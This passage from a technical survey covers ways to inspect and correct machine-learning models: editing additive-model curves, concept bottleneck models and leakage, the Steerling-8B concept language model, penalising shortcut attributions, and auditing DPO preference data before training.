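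The choice of editing tool matters too. One model predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its predicted risk went up and down as breathing became faster than normal. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have removed these fluctuations, but also a long flat stretch typical of children with mild to moderate asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The team chose a tool that changes the curve only enough to stop it from falling, which kept the flat stretch.

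People can disagree about whether a curve needs fixing. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment, which gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven found this plausible, since such applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway. One explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." The other worried that with such a tool, "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." GAM Changer records each edit and requires the user to confirm all of them before saving, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot rule out harmful or malicious changes.

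These edits change only the finished model. If someone retrains it on the same records, the drop after age 100 is likely to return, because the pattern is still in the data. To keep the change, they would have to repeat the edit after retraining or restrict the curves that training can produce.

### Predicting named concepts first

A curve for the brightness of one pixel in an x-ray would mean nothing to a doctor, so concept bottleneck models split a neural network into two parts. The first turns the image into scores for named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space," and the second predicts the answer from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested the approach on grading arthritis in knee x-rays with 10 concepts and on identifying 200 species of birds with 112 attributes such as wing color. The training data must include labels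 for the concepts as well as for the answers.

Suppose the second part of a small model computes the severity of arthritis as 0.5 + 1 × bone spur + 1.5 × narrow joint. For one x-ray, the first part gives scores of 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.2 for a narrow joint, so the computed severity is 1.7. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is only a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, which lowers the computed severity to 0.8.

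This corrects one prediction but leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model is likely to repeat the mistake on the next x-ray with a similar flaw. To prevent that, someone has to add the image to the training data with the label "no bone spur" and continue training. The model gave that label a probability of 0.1, so a negative-logarithm loss like the one for comparisons is 2.30, and the update lowers the spur score for this image and others like it. If the second part learned from the first part's predictions, it may need retraining too, because those predictions have changed.

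*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of past mistakes and their corrections. When a new input is similar enough to a stored one, the program flags a likely error or reuses the correction. The expert then doesn't have to repeat the correction, but the program may reuse it wrongly, because the network can treat two x-rays as similar when only one of them has a flaw.

Koh and colleagues tested corrections to single predictions by using a program to replace predicted concepts with their true values. Replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale. Bird predictions improved greatly only after several groups of attributes were corrected, but the program chose the groups at random and many were probably irrelevant. A real expert would sometimes be wrong and would need time for each correction.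 *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that good results often take many corrections, each requiring costly human work.

How much corrections help also depends on how the two parts were trained. Koh and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Independent training** teaches the second part with the true concepts.
- **Sequential training** teaches it with the concepts that the finished first part predicts.
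- **Joint training** teaches both parts at once, with a loss equal to the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

On the x-rays, independent training gave slightly worse results without corrections but the best results when the program corrected all ten concepts, because the second part had learned from the true concept values. This makes independent training a better choice when experts will make corrections. Joint training can make corrections useless. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the x-rays, so that the concepts counted for very little, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

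### When a concept contains more than its name

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show that a concept's name can be misleading. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits to recognize two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5." They trained a second network to predict from those two scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer for both concepts was "no" for every image. With only that information, the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

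The scores were probabilities, and they varied from image to image even though the right answer was always "no." One digit might get 0.02 and another 0.001, and a network can use that difference to tell them apart. Researchers call this leakage, which occurs when the predicted concepts contain more information about the final answer than the true concepts do.

Leakage makes both reading and editing less reliable. Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task in which the answer depended on three unrelated concepts, and gave the model only two of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network that received the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875, while the concept bottleneck model scored 0.999. The bottleneck model did better because joint training had encoded information about the third concept in its scores for the other two. Someone who corrects one of those scores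 may unknowingly erase some of that information.

One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it on. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a model that does this and learns its concepts separately from the task by definition cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than they expected. Rounded predictions can also be systematically wrong, and the pattern of errors can carry information.

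Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against removing all leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and an animal classifier without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognize reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes accepting leakage but training the model to stay accurate when people set all the concepts to their true values.

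This would keep corrections useful, but people still could not work out the model's answer from the concepts they see. Espinosa Zarlenga responds that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. This response is less convincing for a model that uses only yes-or-no concepts. Such a model may be less accurate, but people can still trace its answer to the listed concepts, because its second part receives nothing else.

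*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels, so that each image has another image's labels. The labels then contain no information about the images, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance (10 percent for ten classes). Higher accuracy indicates leakage. The paper's own model passed, while an earlier one that used continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

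Passing this test does not prove that a concept comes from the right part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input the concepts depended on and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A "wing color" score that depends on the background could be correct for most photographs and still fail in a new setting.

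### A language model with named concepts

Ten concepts can be enough for a model for knee x-rays, but a language model needs concepts for almost anything people write about. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) addressed this problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

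People could not label that much text by hand, so the researchers had an existing language model attach tags to 44 million short passages. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and the language model named the groups. This produced a library of 33,732 concepts, including broad themes, narrow topics and tones of voice. A smaller model then labeled the training text with these concepts.

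People had little part in choosing this vocabulary, but they checked a sample of it. They saw only the words most associated with each concept and judged 55 percent of these lists to form a recognizable idea. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. These ratings suggest that the automatic names are sensible, but they cover about one in a thousand concepts.

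Just before the output, Steerling-8B splits its internal state into three parts:

internal state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are about 100,000 patterns that the model learned without labels. The remainder is whatever the named and unnamed concepts don't capture. Because the output layer only takes weighted sums, the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of contributions from these three parts. A person can therefore see which named concepts raised or lowered a token's score, and by how much. To keep the list short, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

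After the main training, the concepts accounted for 88 percent of the total size of these contributions. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share that people can read is smaller. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder, but kept it because the model's abilities declined too much without it.

They tried to limit leakage. Early in training, they often gave the output layer the labeled concepts instead of the predicted ones, and they penalized overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. Even so, their measure of overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when they later trained the model to follow instructions.

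A person can strengthen or weaken a concept while the model is writing, without retraining it. The program adds a multiple of the concept's internal direction, the list of numbers that represents it, to the model's state. Subtracting the direction from the output to suppress a concept also raised the scores of unrelated tokens, such as "problem" and "breakpoints" for a concept about publishing. To suppress a concept, the program therefore lowers only the scores of tokens that the concept makes more likely.

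Madsen and colleagues first tested strengthening on 72 random concepts. Another language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Strengthening it inside the model | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Strengthening it after further training, including practice in responding | 1.25 | 1.06 |

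Before the further training, strengthening often failed on less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The further training improved both scores, but quality remained well below what a prompt had achieved with the earlier version. Someone who only wants a text about a topic is therefore better off prompting the model for it.

Like a correction to a single x-ray, these changes do not alter the model's parameters. People also cannot add or redefine a concept without further training, though Madsen and colleagues hope that future models will allow it. To help people make more lasting repairs, the system can retrieve training passages similar to an output, where they can start looking for faulty data. Madsen and colleagues stress that similarity does not show that those passages caused the output.

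### What readability costs

Whether readable models are less accurate depends largely on how much of the necessary information their readable parts can hold. For tables of measurements such as hospital records, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that additive models perform about as well as more complex ones. On the knee x-rays, the jointly trained concept model had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 compared with 0.441). Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so basing the prediction only on those concepts lost little information. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

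Identifying birds was harder. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5 percent of them, the joint concept model 19.9 percent, and the other two concept models about 24 percent. But when Koh and colleagues gave each species one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing, the ordinary network's error rose to 63 percent and the joint model's to 48 percent. A concept model that is less accurate than an ordinary network on familiar data may therefore match or outperform it when conditions change.

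For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues report average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, before and after training to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
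| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models average 57.8 before instruction training and 45.4 after it, so Steerling-8B scores about 11 percent lower before the training and 26 percent lower after it. Madsen and colleagues call the model competitive, which is fair for the results before instruction training but generous for those after it. All six of the other models were released by early 2025, so a model that matched them would still be far behind the best models of 2026.

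Part of this gap has causes other than readability. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B's initial training also included little mathematics and code, and a schedule that hid too much of the text damaged its general knowledge, though later training repaired part of this.

A fairer comparison comes from smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained on the same data with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale, so larger models do not lose more performance to it. One reason to expect this is that the layer makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. However, they acknowledge that the layer's large share also puts the smallest readable models at a disadvantage, which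 makes improvement with scale look faster than it is.

The best projection from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual loss of 2.72. But the projection covers only readable models. Measuring how much readability raises the loss at this size would require an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, trained in the same way on the same text, and the comparison does not include one.

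## Correcting a model's explanations

Most neural networks have no word weights, curves or named concepts for people to edit directly. But a program can estimate an attribution for each prediction, and someone who knows the subject can often tell when an attribution is wrong. Explanatory interactive learning trains the model on that person's corrections as well as on ordinary labels.

Correcting a model's explanations is mainly used against shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites models that relied on hospital tags in chest x-rays to diagnose pneumonia. A tag can help if some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, but it is no use at a new hospital.

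### The procedure

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, set out the procedure as an extension of active learning:

1. The program trains a model on the examples labeled so far.
2. It selects another example, usually one where the model is uncertain.
3. It shows the person the example, the model's prediction and an attribution.
4. The person corrects the label if it is wrong, or marks the parts of the attribution that should not matter.
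5. The program turns the correction into a new loss or new training data and updates the model.
6. The cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the person runs out of time.

If the prediction and the attribution are both right, the person has nothing to do. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the correct label, as in active learning. The new case is a correct prediction made for the wrong reason, such as a diagnosis based on the hospital tag. Confirming the label in this case hardly changes the model. Testing the model on other x-rays from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the tag predicts the diagnosis there too.

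Early in training, attributions can be bad enough to draw people's attention to the wrong things. Teso and Kersting therefore suggest showing attributions only after several rounds.

### Penalizing the wrong inputs

One way to use a correction is to add a penalty to the loss when the model relies on inputs that a person marked as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave this loss:

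L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. In it, y is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the predicted probability of class k. The last term keeps the parameters θ small.

The middle term is the explanation penalty. A is a mask, with a 1 for each input j that the person marked as irrelevant and a 0 for the rest. The derivative, called the input gradient, measures how fast the logarithms of the predicted probabilities change as that input changes. Squaring it penalizes strong influence, whether it raises or lowers the prediction. If nobody has marked anything in an example, its mask is all zeros and the penalty has no effect.

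A small logistic model shows how a simplified penalty works. The model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and then p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the probability that the label is 1. If both weights start at 0.5, an example with x = (1, 1) and label 1 gives z = 1 and p = 0.731. Without a correction, the gradient of the loss is p − 1, or −0.269, for each weight, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both weights to 0.527.

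Now a person marks x₂ as irrelevant, and the program adds w₂² to the loss. The slope of this penalty is 2w₂, which is 1, so the total gradient for w₂ becomes 0.731. The same step still raises w₁ to 0.527 but lowers w₂ to 0.427. The correction makes the prediction, which was already right, depend less on x₂, but it also lowers p slightly, to 0.722. With more steps, w₁ keeps growing and w₂ shrinks toward zero.

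For this model, the published penalty is λ₁w₂²(1 − 2p)², so it depends on the prediction p as well as on the squared weight. At p = 0.731, (1 − 2p)² is only 0.21. With λ₁ set to 1 and the last term left out, the step gives weights of 0.518 and 0.496, so w₂ barely changes. The first weight rises less than before because p depends on both weights. Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 in most of their experiments.

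They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 55 percent of the test images right, compared with 96 percent when trained and tested on digits without squares. With a penalty on the squares, accuracy returned to about 96 percent.

### Adding altered copies

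Teso and Kersting's own method, CAIPI, changes the training data instead of the loss. It explains each prediction using LIME, which removes parts of the input in many combinations, records how the prediction changes and fits a small linear model to the results.

When a person marks part of an example as irrelevant, CAIPI makes copies of the example with that part changed but the same label. It can fill the part with random values, switch it to another possible value, or take the value from another example of the same class. The last option fails if the whole class shares the shortcut, for instance if every pneumonia x-ray has the same tag.

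In the logistic model, a copy might have x = (1, −1) and label 1. At the starting weights, p is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.5 for w₁ and 0.5 for w₂. Averaging this gradient with the original example's gives −0.384 and 0.116, so one step moves the weights to 0.538 and 0.488. Only the first input helps predict the label in both examples, so training shifts weight to that input.

In a test on small pictures of clothing with the same kind of gray squares, a network trained without corrections was right 48 percent of the time. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82 percent, and adding several raised it to about 85 percent, close to the result with the penalty. A program supplied the corrections for every image.

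Altered copies work with any kind of model, including decision trees like those in Crayons, while the penalty requires a model with gradients. But altered copies require someone to decide what a sensible replacement looks like, and the penalty does not. Neither method can teach a model a rule it is poorly suited to learn. Teso and Kersting tried corrections on images that followed two rules at once, so the labels could not show which one to use. A linear classifier that favors a few inputs moved toward whichever rule the corrections supported, but one that tends to spread weight over many inputs hardly changed.

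### Diseased leaves on the wrong background

In the best-known application, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. They had 2,410 images of small leaf discs, 504 of them healthy. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient jelly, and a hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths of light, including some that people cannot see.

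The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 99 percent. This was suspiciously high, because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers examined the predictions with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions whose internal activations raise the score of the predicted class. It highlighted the leaf in images of healthy leaves but the agar in images of infected ones. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, so the network had found a real pattern, but one that would not help a farmer.

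A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The team turned this rule into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a penalty on Grad-CAM's internal activations instead of on the pixels. The highlighted regions moved to the leaf, and for infected samples often to the spots.

Accuracy on the original images fell to 95 percent, but a model could still get the answer from the agar in those images. The researchers had no test set without this problem, so they replaced the background with a uniform average.

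| Test images | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better on both altered sets, and on one of them the original network was no better than guessing. But the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have relied on the agar a little, or the artificial backgrounds may themselves have caused errors. Testing it on new leaves on a different surface could have shown which explanation was right.

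The correction failed on ordinary color versions of the same images. The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none reliably stopped the network from using the background. The corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which color images do not contain. A penalty for using the wrong features needs data that also contain suitable features for the network to use instead.

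The biologist made only one decision, which applied to every image. The study is therefore good evidence that expert knowledge can correct a network, but it provides little evidence about correcting a network one image at a time.

### Comparing six methods

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways of using corrections. Four penalize attributions in the marked region and differ in how they compute the attribution. The fifth rewards the model for using the right region, and the sixth adds altered copies of the images to the training data. The shortcuts were gray squares in the images of digits and clothing, and colored patches next to some of the lesions in the skin images, where the task was to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on test images where the known shortcut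 did not help.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| Reward for the right region | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Altered copies | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

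Without any squares in the data, the networks scored 98.8 percent on digits and 89.1 percent on clothing, so the original penalty on input gradients removed the whole effect of the squares. On the skin images, which had real shortcuts instead of planted ones, no method improved accuracy.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks that covered neither the digit nor the square. With the contextual decomposition penalty, these masks raised accuracy on digits by 17.8 points, almost as much as the correct masks did (18.2). They should have made no difference, so something other than the content of the feedback must have caused most of the gain. Anyone testing a correction method can likewise compare real masks with meaningless ones.

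On digits, masks that covered only half of the intended region worked nearly as well as full ones for four of the six methods. The gain fell from 18.5 points to 9.5 with the Grad-CAM penalty. It fell from 20 points to 6.7 with altered copies, because the other half of the square remained in every copy. Most methods also worked on a network that had already learned the shortcut, so a team that finds one late may not have to start over.

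### When the attribution misrepresents the model

A penalty on attributions helps only if the attributions reflect what the model relies on. Otherwise, training can make the attributions look right while the model keeps using the shortcut. One sign of this is that a different explanation method still highlights the marked region.

Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the shortcut region each explanation method marked as important. After they penalized input gradients on the digits, this share fell from 23 to 0 percent according to input gradients, from 39 to 13 percent according to Grad-CAM, and from 60 to 32 percent according to LIME. The change therefore went beyond the method used in training, but someone who checked only input gradients would have concluded that the shortcut was gone. A more direct test is to change the marked region and see whether the predictions change, as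 Schramowski and colleagues did with the backgrounds.

Input gradients can mislead because they describe only tiny changes around one example. Suppose a model's score includes the term (x₂ − 1)². At x₂ = 1 the slope of this term is 0, so a penalty on the gradient there is also 0. But changing x₂ to 3 would raise the score by 4.

Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalize the steepest gradient anywhere near the example:

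penalty = λ · max ‖m · ∇f(x + m · ξ)‖, for all changes ξ smaller than ε

Here m is the person's mask, so only the marked inputs vary. In the example, if x₂ can vary by up to 0.5, the steepest slope is 1, and the penalty is no longer zero. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. One samples random changes, another searches for the worst change and the third computes a guaranteed upper limit.

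They measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples, which usually shows whether a model still relies on a shortcut. The last column gives the best of the three versions.

| Data | No correction | Original penalty | Best new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with gray squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Film reviews with a planted shortcut | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% |
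| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% |

Picking the best version afterward makes the method look better than it would be in practice, because a user would not know in advance which version to choose. Random sampling was best on skin lesions, but on plants it did only slightly better than the original penalty, and its results varied widely between runs. The version with a guaranteed limit was the most dependable on images, beating the original penalty on all three image datasets in the table. Ghitu and colleagues did not report results for it on the film reviews.

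The largest models in these tests were ResNet-18, an image network, and BERT, a 2018 language model far smaller than Steerling-8B. Schramowski and colleagues found right and wrong reasons harder to define for language than for images, a problem that a better penalty cannot solve. A person can outline a hospital tag in an image, but a word such as "not" may be essential in one sentence and irrelevant in the next.

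### When another shortcut takes over

Penalizing one wrong input does not make the model use the right one. Suppose the logistic model has a third input that also matches the label in training but has nothing to do with the real cause. With x = (1, 1, 1), all weights at 0.5 and the same penalty on w₂, one step gives weights of 0.518, 0.418 and 0.518. The weight on the new shortcut increases exactly as much as the weight on the proper input, because nothing in the loss distinguishes the two inputs.

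Friedrich and colleagues saw this with the skin images. After they penalized the colored patches, Grad-CAM highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible shortcut they had not known about. This may partly explain why accuracy did not improve. The usual signs that a model has replaced one shortcut with another are that the marked region no longer matters, accuracy on independent data stays the same, and new attributions point to another irrelevant area.

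The simplest remedy is to continue the cycle by examining the new attributions and correcting them too. Someone who collects only one batch of masks will miss this second shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues also recommend telling the model both which regions are right and which are wrong. Rewarding only the right region is not enough, since in their clothing test this left the network as inaccurate as it had been without corrections.

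The biologist avoided the problem in part by ruling out everything except the leaf. But a shortcut can be part of the object itself. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, trained networks to classify the person in a photograph as male or female. To reduce the use of stereotyped cues, they simulated feedback with outlines that marked everything outside the person as irrelevant. Clothing was inside the outline, so a network could still rely on it without penalty.

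Ross and colleagues proposed another approach for cases where nobody knows the right reason. They train one model, then train a second with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first relied on most, and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among models that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits with gray squares, the second model no longer relied on the squares, but some later ones used them again, so the expert needs to look at all the models rather than just take the last.

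All of these remedies need someone to notice the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls detection a crucial prerequisite because many ways of removing shortcuts depend on already knowing what they are.

### How strong to make the penalty

If the penalty is too strong, the model's attributions look right but its answers get worse. In the logistic model with two inputs, a penalty of 20w₂² instead of w₂² has a slope of 20 at w₂ = 0.5, so one step takes w₂ to −1.47 and p falls to 0.28. The model now gets the example wrong and depends more on x₂ than before the correction. A lower learning rate would avoid this jump, but a strong enough penalty can still outweigh the ordinary loss. In Ross and colleagues' tests, networks with far too strong a penalty did no better than random guessing.

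Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equal in size, as in the worked example with w₂², where the penalty is 0.25 and the loss is 0.31. They found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. The usual method, testing several values on held-out data and keeping the most accurate, does not work well here because it favors too weak a penalty if the held-out data contain the same shortcut.

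Larger image models need a similar balance. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) further trained vision transformers, a widely used type of image model, so that their attributions would match outlines of meaningful parts, such as a bird's beak and wings. One term in the loss raises attributions inside the outlines, and another lowers them outside. With these terms alone, the attributions closely matched the outlines, but accuracy dropped severely.

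Elisha and colleagues prevented this by adding a term that rewards the model for keeping its current prediction. The term does not use the correct label, so it also strengthens wrong predictions. It therefore suits a model that is already accurate better than one that still makes many mistakes.

Accuracy can fall even when the penalty is not too strong. In Satriani and colleagues' study, the network was right 74.6 percent of the time without corrections and 68.4 to 72.4 percent with the penalty. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so any shortcut in the background would have worked on both. Removing it would lower the score even if it made the network more accurate on photographs from elsewhere. One version with altered copies reached 75.4 percent, but this gain also needs caution because it amounts to about two more correct answers on 257 test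 images.

### The cost of marking examples

Drawing an outline takes longer than choosing a label, so the number of corrections matters. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 marked images, 5 percent of the training data, to make a network switch from one rule to another. When they included marked images in every batch, 50 were enough. Anyone with few corrections can do the same without extra work for the person marking the images.

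In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, the penalty on input gradients removed the effect of the gray squares with a few dozen masks, while using altered copies required considerably more. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks for 20 percent of the examples could be enough, and that their quality mattered more than their number. These numbers are probably too low for something like a skin image, because a square in a corner is much easier to outline than most real shortcuts.

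Which examples the person sees also matters. Active learning usually selects uncertain ones, but a model with a strong shortcut may be confident and correct on examples where the shortcut works. Satriani and colleagues compared uncertain examples with ones the network classified correctly with more than 90 percent confidence. They measured how well the attributions overlapped with the person in the photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without corrections, the overlap was 0.32. With five altered copies of each selected photograph, it rose to 0.50 for confident examples but fell to 0.23 for uncertain ones.

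The attributions improved, but accuracy fell to 66.1 percent for the confident examples and 71.2 percent for the uncertain ones. Combining one altered copy with a penalty on confident examples kept most of the improvement in attributions, with an overlap of 0.46. Accuracy was then 74.9 percent, about the same as without corrections.

This study used existing outlines, and Friedrich and colleagues also used ready-made masks. Real people can misread an attribution, lose concentration or be influenced by the order of the examples, so they may need to make more corrections than these experiments suggest.

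Elisha and colleagues removed all the manual work. A language model listed the typical features of each class, and another program found and outlined them in the photographs. The researchers dropped features that the program rarely found. They needed only 1,500 photographs, three for each of 500 classes. The resulting models did better on five sets of unusual images, such as sketches and objects seen from odd angles. They also improved on classes that were not in the further training. Outlines of specific features worked better than outlines of whole objects.

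This makes corrections practical for large image collections, but it leaves a language model to choose which features count as good reasons. Elisha and colleagues allow some features outside the object, and mention water as possible evidence for a duck. That may be reasonable for sorting holiday photographs, but a model that counts ducks on farmland could miss the ones on dry ground. Someone who knows the task could review the list of features before training and remove "water" once for the whole class, much as the biologist ruled out the agar.

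## Checking what preference data will teach a language model

Developers often shape a language model's behavior with preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. A dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, so nobody reads them all, and the model may learn things that nobody intended. Some methods let people review what a model is likely to learn before training starts, and others trace a behavior back to the data afterward.

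### How a pair of responses changes the model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, π₀ is the same probability before DPO, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Δ measures how far training has moved the model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one, and β is a setting that scales it. Before training, Δ is 0, so the loss is 0.69. If training raises the logarithm of the chosen response's probability by 1 and lowers the rejected response's by 1, Δ is 2. With β set to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.31.

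This formula doesn't represent the reason for a preference. Suppose the chosen response is more accurate than the rejected one and also uses bold text. A simple model scores responses as a × accuracy + b × bold, with both weights starting at 0. The gradient is −0.5 for each weight, so the first step raises them equally. Training on a pair of equally accurate responses where the plain one was chosen would lower b. But if accurate responses in the data nearly always use bold text, the model learns to favor both accuracy and bold text.

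People usually use common sense to infer why someone made a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student prefers small classes, not names that come earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model, however, treats every difference it can represent as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

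### Finding what separates chosen from rejected responses

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for unintended lessons in preference data before DPO begins. Their main test uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. Dolci's creators built it largely with automatic rules and a language model that judges responses, so most of its preferences are not direct human judgments.

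The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the language model's activations into internal features, or patterns that people can often describe in words. This one has about 65,000 features, of which roughly 128 are active at a time. The analysis then has six steps:

1. The program runs each pair through the model and records how often each internal feature is active in each response.
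2. It clusters features that tend to be active together. This produces 814 clusters, each treated as one concept, such as religious texts.
3. It sorts the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts in their responses, ignoring which response won.
4. For each concept and group, it measures how much more the concept appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and subtracts the same measure for the rest of the data.
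5. It drops results that point in different directions in two halves of the data, and ranks the rest.
6. A language model, GPT-5-mini, reads examples and writes names and descriptions for the clusters and groups.

Suppose a concept has 10 features, and in one pair 6 of them are active in the chosen response and 2 in the rejected one. The score for that pair is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If the average score is 0.3 among pairs about health and 0.1 among other pairs, the result for health is 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2. Without this second subtraction, many concepts could look preferred just because chosen responses tend to be longer.

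The program doesn't use the winner in step 3 because, if it grouped pairs by which concepts had won, it would later find the same differences it had used to form the groups.

A second version of the analysis groups pairs by prompt to show whether the chosen responses refuse dangerous requests or harmless requests for advice. A count of refusals across the whole dataset can show only that chosen responses refuse more often than rejected ones.

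A person reviews the ranked results in a viewer that shows the generated descriptions, sample prompts and a map of related concepts, then decides which lessons the model should learn.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and compared the model's responses to Dolci prompts before and after. The first version had an R² of 0.9, meaning its predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how much different concepts changed. The version that starts from prompts had an R² of 0.58, partly because many of its groups contain only about 0.1 percent of the data. Both results are for prompts from the training dataset, so predictions for unfamiliar prompts could be less accurate.

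### Links that do not work

One group of pairs in Dolci contains requests for resources on sensitive topics, such as the stigma of unemployment. In Bhalla and colleagues' examples, only the chosen response includes web links. Someone comparing the two responses might also choose the one with links, because links make an answer look well sourced.

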